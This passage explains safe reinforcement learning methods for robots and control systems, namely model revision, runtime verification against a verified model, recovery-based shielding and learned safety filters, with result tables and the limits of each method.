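An agent that starts with a model has a different problem, because the model may contain mistakes. Mason's knowledge revision deals with them by repeating his two-stage method. After the robot learns under a verified policy, a program tests whether the result meets the safety requirements. If it doesn't, the program corrects the model's transition probabilities and rewards, verifies new policies and trains the robot again, reusing what the robot learned for unchanged moves.

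The test comes only after a training run, so it can't prevent violations during the run. Suppose the map gives a risk of 0.05 at RoomB's best-hidden spot, but the real risk is 0.15. The robot would return from 72% of its trips to RoomB instead of 90%, and about 28,000 of 100,000 training trips would end in capture before anyone corrected the map.

Mason's program also can't add a state that the designer left out, such as an unknown room. Because it revises the model only when a policy fails the test, it may never correct a model that exaggerates a danger. The robot then stays out of a room it could safely visit, and the owners lose reward without noticing.

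In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer describe a program that checks a verified model at every step by comparing the latest movement with what the model allows. If the two match, the agent may choose only verified actions, and Fulton and Platzer prove that it never enters an unsafe state while the model is accurate. If they don't match, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may try any action.

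They tested this on a simulated car that has to follow another without hitting it or falling too far behind. In one version the model was accurate. In the other, there was a 5% chance that the gap between the cars would suddenly change. The table shows how the learned policies performed from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps:

| Environment | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
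|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| As modelled | With checks | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| With disturbances | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |
| With disturbances | With checks | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |

The checks prevented nearly all crashes even when the model was slightly wrong, but most of the safe policies were poor at following the other car. The checks also detect a mismatch only after it has happened, so they can't help if the first mismatch is a crash. When disturbances became more frequent, rewarding the agent for returning to conditions the model covered reduced crashes further, from 41 to 34 at a disturbance rate of 50%.

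Recent recovery methods check in advance whether the system can return to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) starts with a simple backup controller and a small region that the system never leaves under that controller. The agent learns a model of the dynamics elsewhere, including how uncertain each prediction is. A shield allows a proposed action only if, with high probability, the backup controller could then return the system to the region without a violation.

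At the end of training, the measured probability of a safe run was 1.000 in all ten test environments. The table compares four of them with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which limit only expected cost. Each entry gives the average return, followed by the probability of a safe run:

| Task | Goodall | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 30.7; 1.000 | 152.0; 0.980 | 171.0; 0.811 |
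| Drive up a hill | 91.3; 1.000 | −30.4; 0.995 | 73.2; 0.884 |
| Avoid an obstacle | 22.9; 1.000 | 15.3; 0.939 | 34.2; 0.000 |
| Hop on one leg | 1,000; 1.000 | 1,005; 0.976 | 624; 0.000 |

Some of the lost return on the moving cart was probably avoidable. A shield given the exact dynamics achieved a return of 65.1 without a violation, although it was tested on an easier version of the task with no random disturbances. On the hopping task, the robot received the full reward for staying upright, but Goodall's shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action.

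These figures describe the finished system. Early in training, before the learned model's uncertainty estimates were reliable, the system temporarily violated its safety constraints. The proof of safety assumes reliable estimates, so it doesn't cover this early period, when the agent has learned the least and most needs protection.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned filter instead of a backup controller. The agent starts with some recorded data and trains several models on it. The filter keeps the agent away from failures and from regions where the models' predictions differ, because the agent treats its knowledge there as unreliable. As new data bring the predictions into agreement over a wider area, the filter gradually becomes less strict.

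The agent failed at most once in each of ten complete training runs on a task in which a cart carrying a balanced pole had to reach a target. On this task and on a simulated walking robot, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. However, the method has no formal safety guarantee, because the models' predictions can agree and still be wrong. The agent also stopped improving early on the walking robot, whose state has 17 dimensions. The team suspects that it was too slow to expand its known safe region.
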